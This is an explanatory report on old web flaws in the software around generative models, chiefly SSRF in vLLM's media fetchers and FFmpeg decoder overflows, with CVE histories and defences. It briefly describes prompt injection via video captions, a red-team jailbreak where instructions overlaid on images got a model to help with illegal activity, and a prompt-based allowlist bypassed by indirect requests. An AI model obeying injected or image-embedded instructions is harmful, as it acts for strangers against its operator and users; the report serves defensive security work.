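# Old web vulnerabilities in the media and tool software around generative models

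## The software around a generative model

A generative model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into text, pictures or sound. The file does nothing by itself, so it depends on ordinary programs to load the weights, fetch links, decode media, store files and carry out actions. Much of this surrounding software resembles the software that has run behind websites for decades, and security researchers keep finding the same kinds of flaws in it. Such a flaw can let an outsider take control of a machine or steal the passwords on it, even if the model works as intended.

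### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a link to a video into a chatbot and asks for a summary, saved to a file. Nobody in this example means any harm. The work happens roughly in the order below, though products divide it differently and a small one may combine several of the parts in a single program.

The request arrives at a gateway, a program that accepts connections from anyone on the internet, checks who is calling and passes requests to the machines behind it. The gateway holds every customer's keys or login records and, if the product uses an outside model provider, the operator's key for that provider. It can also reach the operator's private network, which the user cannot.

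When a request contains only a video's address, a link fetcher downloads the video. In vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server (the program that loads a model and answers requests to it), the fetcher is part of the server. According to vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs*, a chat request can include a video link, and the server gives up on the download after 30 seconds unless the operator changes the limit. Because the fetcher runs inside the operator's network, a stranger can submit a link that makes it connect to anything the server can reach. That may include internal databases and, in a cloud, the metadata service, an internal address from which a machine can obtain its settings and temporary credentials. vLLM's maintainers advise operators to list the domains the fetcher may contact. NVIDIA set stricter defaults for Dynamo, its framework for serving models across many machines. According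 to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, Dynamo's workers reject all media until the operator enables it, and even then they reject unencrypted links and hostnames that resolve to private addresses.

The download is a compressed file, which the model cannot use until a decoder unpacks it into still frames. Another open-source inference server, mistral.rs, decodes video before passing it to the model, and mistral.rs' *Set up video input* tells users with decoding trouble to check their copy of FFmpeg, a general-purpose media toolkit far older than today's chatbots. A decoder processes bytes arranged however the file's maker chose. It needs no passwords or network access, but if it runs inside the server's process, it can access everything that process can. Small files can also unpack into enormous ones, so vLLM by default rejects images above about 179 million pixels and audio longer than ten minutes.

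The inference server then passes the frames and the user's words to the model, which produces the summary. The server holds the model's weights and traces of other people's requests. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, warns that customers who share a server also share its caches. The server may also hold many credentials. When vLLM runs across several machines under Ray, a system for spreading programs over a cluster, it copies the main process's environment variables to the other machines, except those on a short exclusion list. Operators commonly keep secrets in these variables, and the maintainers list cloud storage keys and tokens for internal services among the examples of what one might want to exclude.

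The user also wanted a file. A model can only produce output, so it includes a structured request to write the file, and a tool server carries out the request. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as a standard way to connect models to databases, file systems and other services. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. It accepts a tool name and arguments, here a file name and the text of the summary. It also holds the permissions and credentials its tools need. Here that is permission to write to a folder, but in other products it might be a database password or access to a code repository.

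The last component is the file store, which accepts a name and some content. It may hold other customers' uploads, and the same disk may hold the model's weights or the inference server's caches. The inference server vLLM loads its cache files without verifying their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code, so anyone who can write to the cache folder may be able to run code on the server.

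### Trust boundaries

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a logical line between areas of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, or two separate containers. Calls that cross the line often need authentication. The receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted and validate or block it.

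The video request crosses such a line twice before anything reaches the model. The user controls the link, which crosses at the gateway, and whoever runs the linked website controls the video, which crosses at the fetcher. These may be different people, and the operator has checked the identity of at most one of them, so a login at the gateway does not protect against a malicious video. If the fetcher connects to an address it should have refused, or the decoder mishandles a malformed frame, the harm happens before the model runs, so replacing the model would not fix the flaw.

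Data crosses a boundary again when it passes from the model to the tool server. This crossing is easier to overlook because the request comes from the operator's own model. In *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, a post for the security company Endor Labs, Kennedy (2026) argues that developers should place models outside the trust boundary altogether because of prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow someone other than its operator or user. A caption in the video could contain such text, and the tool server might then receive a file name that the caption writer chose. Kennedy's advice seems sound even for someone who expects models to become much better at resisting injection, since a tool server can easily check a file name but cannot check why the model produced it.

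Attacks on the model itself work differently. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. An adversarial image is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it. In both cases the fetcher and decoder work correctly, and the failure is in the model's computation. The developer can respond with more training or a filter, but neither is certain to work. A flaw in the surrounding software is more often a missing check that a programmer can add. A jailbreak by itself produces a bad answer, whereas a flaw in a fetcher or decoder can expose credentials or allow remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands of their choice on someone else's machine.

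Prompt injection is an attack on the model, but the harm it does depends largely on the tools connected to the model and what those tools check.

### Why strangers can reach these programs

These programs are reachable partly because their job requires it. An operator can hide a database behind a firewall, but a chatbot that accepts videos needs a program that opens files from strangers.

Engineers wrote many of the internal parts for research clusters, where presumably only colleagues could connect. vLLM, for example, relies on PyTorch Distributed to exchange data between the processors running a model. PyTorch Distributed has no authorization step, for performance reasons. It sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere, and in a common configuration it listens on every network interface of the machine, even when vLLM runs on a single computer. PyTorch's developers regard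 this as intended behaviour, for use on private networks only. Ray is built on a similar assumption, and any user who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on every machine in it. These choices are reasonable inside a closed laboratory network but become dangerous when an operator puts the software on a network that outsiders can reach.

Authentication is often optional or partial. An operator can set a key for vLLM's web interface, but the key protects only some of its functions. Anyone who can connect can use the others, including those that run the model, pause it or change its weights. The maintainers disclose this in vLLM's security guide and tell operators not to rely on the key alone. They recommend a gateway that allows access to only a short list of functions.

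Some of vLLM's defaults are strict. It connects to tool servers only if the operator asks for them, and it allows add-on weights to be loaded while the server is running only if the operator changes two separate settings.

### How flaws enter the public record

Security researchers sort flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of weakness. A handful of types account for most of what follows:

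- Server-side request forgery (SSRF, CWE-918) lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider cannot reach.
- Path traversal (CWE-22) lets a supplied file name lead outside its intended folder.
- Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) means rebuilding program objects from untrusted bytes in a format that can make the program run code.
- Command injection (CWE-77 and CWE-78) lets outside text become part of a command that the machine runs.
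- Missing authentication (CWE-306) leaves a sensitive function open to anyone who can connect.
- Decoder flaws, which fall under several CWE numbers, let a malformed media file crash a decoder or corrupt its memory.

A CVE identifies one disclosed vulnerability, rather than a type of vulnerability. MITRE runs the CVE program, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA is its only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Several hundred organizations, many of them software suppliers, may assign CVE identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organization whose remit best fits the vulnerability, often the supplier itself, gets the first chance to assign one. If it declines, or does not respond within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body decides.

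Two of these rules affect what anyone can learn by counting CVEs. Under the first, a flaw in code shared by several products gets only one CVE number. A bug in FFmpeg is therefore listed under FFmpeg, and a search for the names of inference servers can miss it. Under the second, numbering authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but they may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. PyTorch's unprotected channels seem to qualify for this exception. If so, a server can be open to attack without having a CVE.

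Most records also carry a CVSS score, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but is a poor guide to whether anyone is exploiting it. The US standards agency NIST used to add its own score to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST stopped routinely scoring flaws that already had a score from the numbering authority (NIST, 2026). The score on a recent entry may therefore be the supplier's rating of its own product. For evidence of real attacks, defenders turn to CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which The Hacker News (2026) lists first among the criteria NIST now uses to choose which entries to analyse.

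Open-source projects often announce flaws in GitHub security advisories. An advisory names the affected package and versions, the severity, the CWE type and the CVE number if there is one, but it has no field for whether a language model was involved. To study such advisories in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) therefore had to search by keyword, which produced 295 advisories, and then read up on all 133 affected packages to work out which ones had much to do with language models. One of their examples, an unsafe deserialization flaw in vLLM, has the same CWE label that it would have in software unrelated to language models.

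### Self-hosted software and hosted services

When vLLM's maintainers fix a flaw, they can publish a new version and an advisory, but each organization that runs vLLM on its own machines has to install the update. Until it does, attackers can learn from the advisory about a flaw its machines still have. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the provider fixes the flaw on its own machines, and customers don't have to do anything.

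Customers often heard nothing about cloud flaws, either. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) traces this practice to a 2019 CVE rule that allowed a cloud flaw to receive a CVE number only if customers or other companies had to act. Microsoft (2024) announced that it would issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had anything to install. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes a later example, a flaw in Azure Automation with a severity score of 9.9 that Microsoft had found in its own testing and already fixed.

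The current CVE rules forbid authorities from assigning or refusing a CVE number solely because the technology is cloud or AI, and they provide a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. The rules do not require disclosure, but an authority "should" disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires others to act. It can decide whether to disclose other flaws.

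AI companies have begun to join the CVE system. Anthropic became a numbering authority on July 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). OpenAI assigns numbers to flaws in its products and services that outsiders report, but its policy excludes flaws found through its standard internal security processes (OpenAI, 2025), so those that its own staff find and fix this way can stay out of the record. The public evidence is therefore weighted towards open-source servers and tools, and a shortage of CVEs for the big hosted chatbots is only weak evidence that their fetchers and decoders have had fewer flaws.

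## Server-side request forgery when a model server fetches links

vLLM offers the fullest public account of how link fetching goes wrong in an inference server. Between October 2025 and April 2026 its maintainers published three advisories on the subject. All three concern server-side request forgery (SSRF).

### What the server lends

Services on private networks often accept or reject a request based on where it comes from. A database may refuse every connection from the internet but accept any connection from the machine next to it. An outsider who can choose the address that a server contacts can therefore send requests from the server's position on the network without breaking into the server. In *Day 14* (2026), the developer wycats, whose product saves any web page a user links to, explains that the attack is called "forgery" because the attacker fakes where the request comes from.

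For a fetch to count as SSRF, the outsider must choose at least part of the address, the server must send the request, and the outsider must be unable to contact the destination directly. The last condition separates SSRF from ordinary use, although the code that sends the request may be identical in both cases. If a user pastes a link to a picture in a public encyclopedia and the chatbot's server downloads it, the user gains nothing from the server's position because they could have downloaded the picture themselves. Wessels, Koch and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line between legitimate and forged server-side requests in *SSRF vs. Developers*.

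A link that loads in the user's own browser is not server-side request forgery, because the server does not make the request. If a chatbot's answer includes a picture and the browser fetches it, the request comes from the user's network, where it might reach the user's printer but not the operator's database. The picture can still do other harm, for instance if its address carries private text from the conversation to a stranger's website.

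How much an attacker learns depends on what the server does with the reply. A service that previews web pages returns the text it fetches, so it would also return the text of an internal page. An inference server that expects an image would presumably reject a page of text, but the internal service has still received the request and may act on it.

### The metadata service

The most valuable destination for a forged request is often the cloud's metadata service. A rented cloud machine usually starts as a copy of a generic disk, so it must get its name, network settings and permissions from this service.

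The operator gives the machine a role that allows it to, for example, read one storage folder, and the metadata service issues temporary credentials for that role. This design is mostly sensible because operators don't have to keep permanent passwords on the disk.

In its simplest form, the metadata service requires no password, on the assumption that only software on the same machine can send it requests. SSRF breaks that assumption. curl_cffi's *Security*, the guide to a Python library for fetching web pages, describes a preview service that follows a link to the metadata service and returns Amazon credentials to whoever supplied the link. Until the credentials expire, that person could use them from their own computer for anything the role permits. An inference server may need a role that can read model weights from storage, and a careless operator may have given it much broader permissions.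 Fetching one link can therefore lead to theft from a storage service that has no flaw of its own.

Cloud providers also offer stricter versions of the service, which require a special header or a preliminary request that a plain link fetcher does not send. A fetcher's developer cannot assume that every operator uses these versions.

### Three advisories for vLLM

Red Hat logged the first vLLM flaw on June 18, 2025, according to its *Bug 2373716 (CVE-2025-6242)* (2025), and the flaw became public on October 7, almost sixteen weeks later. vLLM's media downloader accepted links from users "without adequate restrictions on the target hosts", in the words of GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025). The flaw has a severity score of 7.1 and affects every version from 0.5.0 up to, but not including, 0.11.0.

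The advisory's main example involves llm-d, a system for running vLLM across a cluster of machines. The copies of vLLM share a network with management services, which track information such as the computations each copy has cached. An outsider could have destabilized the cluster by making vLLM send false reports to one of these services. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) explains that the system around vLLM cannot easily distinguish the requests vLLM sends on its own from those a user provoked.

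To fix the vulnerability, the maintainers added an option that lets operators list the domains from which vLLM may download media. The option has no effect until an operator sets it, so GitLab's stated solution of upgrading to version 0.11.0 or above is incomplete. According to vLLM's current security guide, if the operator has set no list, a malicious user can still make vLLM send requests to internal services, including the metadata service. A vulnerability scanner that only compares version numbers would presumably report such a server as fixed.

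The second advisory, from January 27, 2026, concerns operators who did set a list of permitted hosts. A program has to split a web address into parts, such as the host name and the file path, before it can use it. vLLM used one Python library to do this when it checked the host against the operator's list and another when it downloaded the file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail*, the two libraries treated one character differently. A link could therefore pass the check as a permitted host but make vLLM download from a different one. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.14.1.

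OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 7.1, the same as the first, but rates it as easier to exploit and less disruptive, even though the two advisories describe the possible harm in almost identical words.

The third advisory followed on April 6, 2026. vLLM includes a batch runner, a program that processes a file of many requests, such as recordings to transcribe. The runner downloaded the recordings with its own function, which did not check addresses. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026), anyone who controlled the contents of the batch file could make the server connect to internal services. The full advisory, which the security company Corgea reproduces, contrasts this function with a safer one already present elsewhere in the project.

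The flaw first appeared in version 0.16.0, when the project gained a new unchecked fetcher after the maintainers had already repaired the old one twice. They fixed the flaw in 0.19.0. vLLM's guide from shortly after the first repair covered permitted domains and redirects but did not mention the batch runner. According to the current guide, the list of permitted domains also applies to the batch runner.

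This last flaw scores 5.4, lower than January's 7.1 only because the raters judged that an attacker could learn a little rather than a lot. Perhaps they reasoned that a batch runner returns transcripts and not the files it downloads. But this advisory's summary, unlike those of the other two, names the cloud metadata service as a possible target, so the lower score probably shouldn't reassure operators much.

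A link check is useful only if it applies to the request the server actually sends, and the software has to apply it to every request. To make sure the check matches the request, developers can parse each URL once and use the result for both the check and the download. To cover every request, they can route all downloads through one shared function and search the code for anything else that opens a connection. That search has to include the decoders, since some media files link to other files and a toolkit such as FFmpeg may try to open them itself.

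Other developers have since made the simplest of these mistakes. Laravel is a popular framework for building websites, and its AI toolkit let users attach files to a chat by giving a link. Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, reports that in two of the toolkit's adapters, the server fetched that link without validating it. The Laravel team fixed the flaw in September 2026. It had a severity score of 5.3 but no CVE number when Barnes wrote, so he warned that scanners that rely on CVE numbers might miss it.

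### Redirects and misleading names

A link can also pass a check and still lead inside the network if the server checks only the first address. One way this happens is through a redirect, in which a website answers a request by telling the caller to go to another address. Websites often use redirects for short links and for pages that have moved, and most fetching software follows them automatically. If an outsider's public website redirects the server to an internal address, this is SSRF by the definition above, because the outsider chose the final destination.

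A list of permitted domains does not remove this problem, because a website on the list may redirect the model server elsewhere. vLLM's maintainers therefore suggest that operators also turn off redirects for media links, which is a separate setting.

Domain names cause a similar difficulty. Computers connect to numerical addresses, which they look up by name in the domain name system (DNS). A domain's owner chooses which address the name returns, and can choose that of a machine on someone else's private network. If the server checks only the name, the link looks like one to an ordinary public website. Looking up the address during the check helps, but the fetcher must then connect to that same address, because a second lookup may return a different one.

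The fetcher that wycats built handles these cases in layers. It validates the address, repeats the validation at every redirect, and connects only to the IP address that passed. Some pages need a full browser, which sends many requests of its own, so wycats routes those requests through a filtering proxy.

Few developers want to write all this themselves. A library can do part of it, but they then depend on its maintainers to get it right. A developer could easily build a model's link fetcher with a library like curl_cffi, though it is not AI software. Before version 0.15.0, curl_cffi followed redirects to internal addresses, a flaw that OSV's *CVE-2026-33752* (2026) scores at 8.6. Version 0.15.0 fixed this, apparently by adding a "safe" mode that rejects redirects to internal and private addresses. The maintainers recommend this mode for any server program that fetches links from users.

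A CVE published on December 4, 2026 describes a flaw that lets an outsider get past the safe mode. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-144579* (2026) lists versions 0.15.0 through 0.17.0 as affected, so the flaw dates back to 0.15.0, the version that fixed the previous one. A single company, VulnCheck, scored it 9.2 on the newest version of the CVSS scale and 8.6 on the older one. OffSeq had no evidence of attacks that day and listed no fixed version.

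Developers who had followed the maintainers' advice were thus in much the same position as the vLLM operators who had set a list of domains before January. Until a fix is released, they can set the library not to follow redirects. They also need their own check on the first address, because the maintainers say the safe mode applies only to redirects.

### Whether this is a bug when fetching links is the product

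One could object that a program that fetches the links it receives is working as intended. On this view, the fault lies with internal services that trust every machine on their network, or with the operator who put a link fetcher on that network.

The objection has some merit, and curl_cffi's maintainers defend the library's default behaviour on similar grounds. By default, it follows redirects to any address, as does requests, a widely used Python library. The maintainers consider this fine for desktop applications and scripts, presumably because the person running the script can already reach whatever the script can. They call it dangerous on a server that fetches links that users submit.

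vLLM's maintainers have acknowledged three vulnerabilities, but they still leave it to each operator to decide which destinations to allow. In effect, they treat a missing or broken control as their bug and an unused control as the operator's responsibility. NVIDIA's stricter default for Dynamo, which refuses private addresses, seems better for software that strangers can reach, because an operator who has never heard of SSRF gets some protection.

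The definition of SSRF also resolves much of the objection. When a public chatbot offers to open any link, it means pages that its users could open themselves. Hardly any legitimate users need it to open the operator's database, so refusing internal addresses rarely affects them. wycats sees no conflict here, and describes the link fetcher as both the core of the product and the most dangerous program in the project.

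Link fetching is harder to secure in a company's internal assistant, because the assistant may need to read private documents at internal addresses. Access to those documents can differ between employees, so the server has to check what the requesting user is allowed to read, which it cannot determine from a list of addresses.

In either case, someone has to decide which destinations to refuse, and specifications often leave this out. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI coding agents on programming tasks built from real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. The agents wrote working, secure code in 2.4% of attempts at the SSRF tasks (about three of 126), compared with 34.3% at tasks involving memory safety.

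According to Wu and colleagues, the gap exists because careful programmers check array bounds as part of writing good code, whereas the choice of forbidden destinations is a policy that the code itself does not reveal. They then repeated all the tasks with four of the agents, adding a sentence that asked for secure code. Overall success rose 15 to 21 percentage points for three of them, while the SSRF results stayed near the bottom. The SSRF tasks came from only seven vulnerabilities, so the exact percentage means little, but the agents did poorly on them with and without the reminder.

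Software written before coding agents became common was not much safer from server-side request forgery. Wessels and colleagues searched PHP applications for places where an attacker's input could influence a request sent by the server. They found 237 such data flows, nearly all of them vulnerable, and only two applications were safe. They concluded that developers were still unaware of the danger. Model servers therefore have a problem that web developers had not solved, and accepting links to pictures, audio and video creates more places for it to occur.

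### Forbidden addresses and permitted domains

A fetcher can block addresses its developer knows to be internal, or accept only domains its operator has approved. Blocking is the weaker protection because any internal address the developer missed gets through.

Even a careful author can find it hard to make the list complete. The one wycats uses has thirteen address ranges in IPv4, the older internet format. It also needs entries for IPv6, the newer format, partly because some IPv6 addresses contain an IPv4 address. wycats warns that the first thirteen would be worthless without them.

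Such lists also fail in ordinary software. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-114730* (2026) describes how to bypass the list of forbidden networks in Roundcube, a webmail program. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) describes failed address checks in an MCP server that fetches web pages.

Mistakes in a list of permitted domains are usually safer than mistakes in a blocklist. If an operator forgets a domain, a legitimate download fails, a user reports it and the operator adds the domain. An outsider cannot add a domain to the list and normally does not control the DNS records of the domains already on it. The server must still enforce the list correctly, as vLLM's second advisory showed. The list also does not make the files safe, since a permitted site may host a malformed video that a stranger uploaded.

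Enforcement of the list of permitted destinations also belongs in the fetcher's code. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested an application in which a language model could send web requests. Putting the list in the model's prompt blocked direct requests for other addresses but gave inconsistent protection when the request arrived indirectly.

Users bear most of the inconvenience of a permitted list. A chatbot with such a list might open a picture on Wikimedia but refuse the same picture on the user's own website. Turning off redirects also breaks short links and downloads from websites that send visitors to a second server for the file. The inconvenience is small for a company whose application receives all its media from one storage service, and users can sometimes download a blocked file and upload it instead.

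A chatbot that is supposed to read the whole web can't be limited to a list of permitted addresses. Its developers have to rely on a list of forbidden addresses instead, and check the IP address against it when the fetcher connects and again after every redirect. That list will probably have gaps, so the operator also needs network rules that keep the fetcher from reaching internal machines.

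## Flaws in decoding images, audio and video

After a server downloads a media file or receives one from a user, a decoder turns it into pixels or sound samples for the model. Decoders were a weak point of websites long before chatbots. Many websites used a program called ImageMagick to resize images, and in 2016 security researchers disclosed that an uploaded picture could make it run an attacker's commands.

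### Why decoders fail

A 12-million-pixel photograph takes up about 36 megabytes if a computer stores every pixel in full. Compressed formats save space by storing a description from which software, called a decoder, can rebuild the picture. The file usually begins with basic facts about the picture, such as its width and height. The decoder reserves enough memory for a picture of that size, then fills it using the rest of the file.

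Whoever made the file chose all of these numbers, which may contradict each other. If a decoder reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it, the extra data overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it. This is called a heap overflow when it happens in the heap, the memory a program reserves as it runs. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who can choose the extra data may be able to change what the program does next, which can lead to remote code execution.

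Python and many other languages check each write to memory and stop the program if it goes out of bounds. C and C++ mostly don't, but programmers still use them for most decoders because they are fast, and a minute of video can contain 1,800 frames. vLLM is largely a Python program, but it passes video to C and C++ libraries, so it is exposed to their memory errors.

The number of formats adds to the problem. FFmpeg's decoding library handles hundreds of them, according to *PixelSmash* (2026), a report by the software security company JFrog. A program that accepts any video usually lets FFmpeg pick the decoder that fits the file. A stranger can therefore submit a file that makes the program run a decoder hardly any legitimate user needs.

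Some formats also let one file refer to others, for example when a long video is stored in many pieces. Even without a memory error, a decoder that follows such a reference may open a private file or connect to an internal address.

### Malformed files and misleading pictures

Microsoft's AI red team, which tests the company's AI products by attacking them, has reported one attack on a model through a picture and another on a decoder through a malformed file.

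*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team asked in text, but often complied when they overlaid the instructions on an image. The team attributed this to insufficient safety training. Such training cannot stop a malformed file, because the file exploits the decoder before the model runs.

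One flaw in vLLM could mislead a model, although the cause was ordinary code. vLLM mixed recordings with several channels down to one before passing the sound to a model. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026040407* (2026) explains that vLLM's audio library did this differently from the international standard, so a person and a model could hear different things in the same recording. The advisory mentions speech recognition, content moderation and voice authentication as uses that could suffer. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.18.0, which required no retraining, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-34760* gives it a severity score of 5.9.

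### Microsoft's video-processing product

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a generative AI application they red-teamed decoded video with an outdated version of FFmpeg. By uploading a malicious video file, a user could make the service send requests to internal resources, and potentially gain greater privileges in the system.

This is server-side request forgery, but with no submitted link to check. FFmpeg opens the connections itself, so they also bypass any checks in the service's URL fetcher.

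The product's developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation also protects against similar flaws that nobody has found yet, and it should cause few problems, since a decoder that already has the whole file rarely needs a network connection. However, isolation would not stop a memory error, and an attacker who took over the decoder could still use anything else in its environment.

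Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the product, the FFmpeg version or a CVE number, so outsiders can't tell how long the fix had been available before the team found the old copy.

### How two modest faults in vLLM became critical

Much more is public about CVE-2026-22778, which vLLM's maintainers disclosed on February 2, 2026. It combines a fault in an error message with a fault in a decoder.

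Address space layout randomization makes heap overflows harder to exploit. Each time a program starts, the operating system places its parts at unpredictable positions in memory. An attacker who can overwrite some of that memory usually also has to know where something else is, and a wrong guess tends to crash the program. Randomization often limits the damage to a crash, but it doesn't remove the overflow.

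vLLM gave away one of those positions. When it received an image that Pillow, a Python image library, could not identify, Pillow produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the user. Such a message is harmless on a programmer's own screen, where it can help with debugging. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the address reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. In the units that engineers use, about 32 bits of uncertainty shrank to three.

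The other fault was a heap overflow in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that can also appear inside video files. It had been public since September 9, 2025, as CVE-2025-9951. Red Hat's *Bug 2394075 (CVE-2025-9951)* (2025) rated it medium. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, postponed the repair, and its *CVE-2025-9951* page called the fault a "minor issue". vLLM used FFmpeg indirectly, through the computer vision library OpenCV, whose Python package included a vulnerable copy.

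An outsider could use both faults together to run commands on the server by submitting a link to a malicious video. The combination scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as affected, and only if the server runs a model that accepts video. vLLM requires no login by default. Setting an API key did not prevent the attack, because one of the functions the key leaves unprotected accepted the same kind of request.

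The faults were worse together partly because the overflow let an attacker change memory but not find the right place in it, and the error message revealed that location.

vLLM's role as a server also mattered. On a desktop computer, someone normally has to open a malicious video, whereas vLLM downloads and decodes whatever a stranger links to. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* gives the lack of any login or user action as a reason for rating the combination critical. Assessments attached to the two CVE records differ in a similar way. The one in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9951 (GCVE-0-2025-9951)* (2025) judges that attackers could not automate an attack on the FFmpeg flaw, while the one in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) judges that they could automate an attack on vLLM.

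Debian's rating was a poor guide for anyone running a public model server, though it may have been reasonable for FFmpeg on an ordinary computer. An operator who fixes only flaws rated severe would probably have left this one unpatched for months.

Version 0.14.1 fixed both faults by requiring a newer OpenCV package with a patched FFmpeg and adding a filter that removed memory addresses from error messages before sending them. Miggo's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in a security company's database, says that the maintainers applied this filter to all error responses, but they had missed some. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), they introduced the filter on January 9, 2026, and six days later added an interface that did not use it. Further additions in March and May did not use it either.

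The remaining leak received its own identifier, CVE-2026-54236, in June, and the maintainers fixed it in version 0.23.1rc0. OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) gives it a score of 5.3, which suggests that the first fault would have seemed modest without the second. As with vLLM's batch runner, new code lacked a protection that older code already had.

### Copies of FFmpeg inside other packages

Updating FFmpeg through the operating system would not have changed vLLM, so an operator who did this after reading about the JPEG2000 flaw in September 2025 might have wrongly believed the problem was fixed.

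Many Python packages, including the video-reading library PyAV, come with ready-to-run copies of the libraries they need. PyAV's developers say in Ecosyste.ms' *pyav-ffmpeg* that this is meant to spare users "error-prone compilations". The OpenCV package loads the copy of FFmpeg in its own folder, so only a new OpenCV package can replace that copy.

A fix therefore has to pass through several projects. FFmpeg's developers correct the code, OpenCV's maintainers build a package that contains the correction, vLLM's maintainers require the new package, and the operator installs it. In this case, almost five months passed between the publication of the FFmpeg flaw and vLLM's advisory. Safety's *PyPi* (2022) records that an earlier FFmpeg flaw, from 2022, also had to be fixed in OpenCV's Python package through a separate release, version 4.7.0.

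Software inventories can miss these copies. A simple inventory lists the packages that a package manager installed, so it shows OpenCV and its version number but not the FFmpeg inside it. A scanner that searches this inventory for a flaw listed under FFmpeg finds no match, but some scanners can also recognize the library by examining the compiled files.

vLLM's own CVE makes the problem visible to its operators, but other programs that include the same OpenCV package may have no such record. Even the vLLM entry is easy to overlook in a search for decoder flaws. NVD files it only under the exposure of sensitive information in log files, while GitLab also lists the heap overflow.

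The operating system's copy of FFmpeg can also remain unpatched. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for Ubuntu 24.04 but none for 22.04, where the maintainers considered the change "too intrusive". A vLLM server may depend on two copies of FFmpeg, because vLLM's July 2026 release notes mention TorchCodec, an additional decoding library that uses the system's copy. An operator who used both libraries would have to update both copies.

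Replacing a package can also break something else. OpenCV's package includes copies of FFmpeg and OpenSSL, a cryptography library. On machines set to follow FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptography, the old OpenSSL in the newer package made vLLM crash at startup. In *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency*, rdwj (2026) complained that users had to install either a package with a critical vulnerability or one that crashed under FIPS. rdwj argued that most users only process text and don't need a video decoder.

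That argument seems right, but a project member replied that vLLM still needed OpenCV for video because the alternative, PyAV, had licensing problems. The proposal was still open in late May 2026.

Another project, Unstructured, did remove the decoder. This library extracts text from documents, often for a language model to use. It needs OpenCV to analyse images of pages but has no use for video. *feat*, the note on an Unstructured code change from about April 2026, describes replacing the standard OpenCV packages in the project's container images with a version built without FFmpeg. The change eliminated 14 known FFmpeg flaws, and the developers checked that the library could still read text from a real document.

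### New flaws in old decoders

Operators who need video have to keep their software updated. In June 2026, JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-8461, a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a video editing format. Standard builds of FFmpeg included the decoder, although few chatbot users are likely to upload MagicYUV files. The flaw received a severity score of 8.8, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8461* lists two of the company's AI products as affected.

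JFrog names vLLM among the projects that inherited the flaw, but its demonstration of code execution used other software and worked only with address randomization turned off. With normal settings, JFrog showed that a malicious file could reliably crash the programs it tested. A crash is still serious for a model server with many customers, though much less serious than an attacker taking control of the machine.

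FFmpeg 8.1.2 fixed that flaw but contained another. SUSE's *CVE-2026-64832* describes a memory error in the code that versions 4.4 through 8.1.2 use to decode video on NVIDIA hardware. Model servers often have NVIDIA processors, but the flaw affects only those that use them to decode video through FFmpeg.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls FFmpeg one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world, so these flaws do not mean that its developers are unusually careless. Much of the testing is fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program millions of random files and watch for crashes. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in the decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a 2010 reorganization of the code turned it into a vulnerability.

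The flaw was not severe, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The low cost of the search is more worrying for operators with old copies of FFmpeg. Several hundred runs over its code cost about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities. If finding decoder flaws stays this cheap, FFmpeg will probably need security updates more often, and a copy left without updates for a year will contain more publicly known flaws.

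### Valid files that exhaust memory

Small, valid files can unpack into enormous ones, and updating FFmpeg does not prevent this. The server needs limits to guard against such files, but several of vLLM's limits did not fully work.

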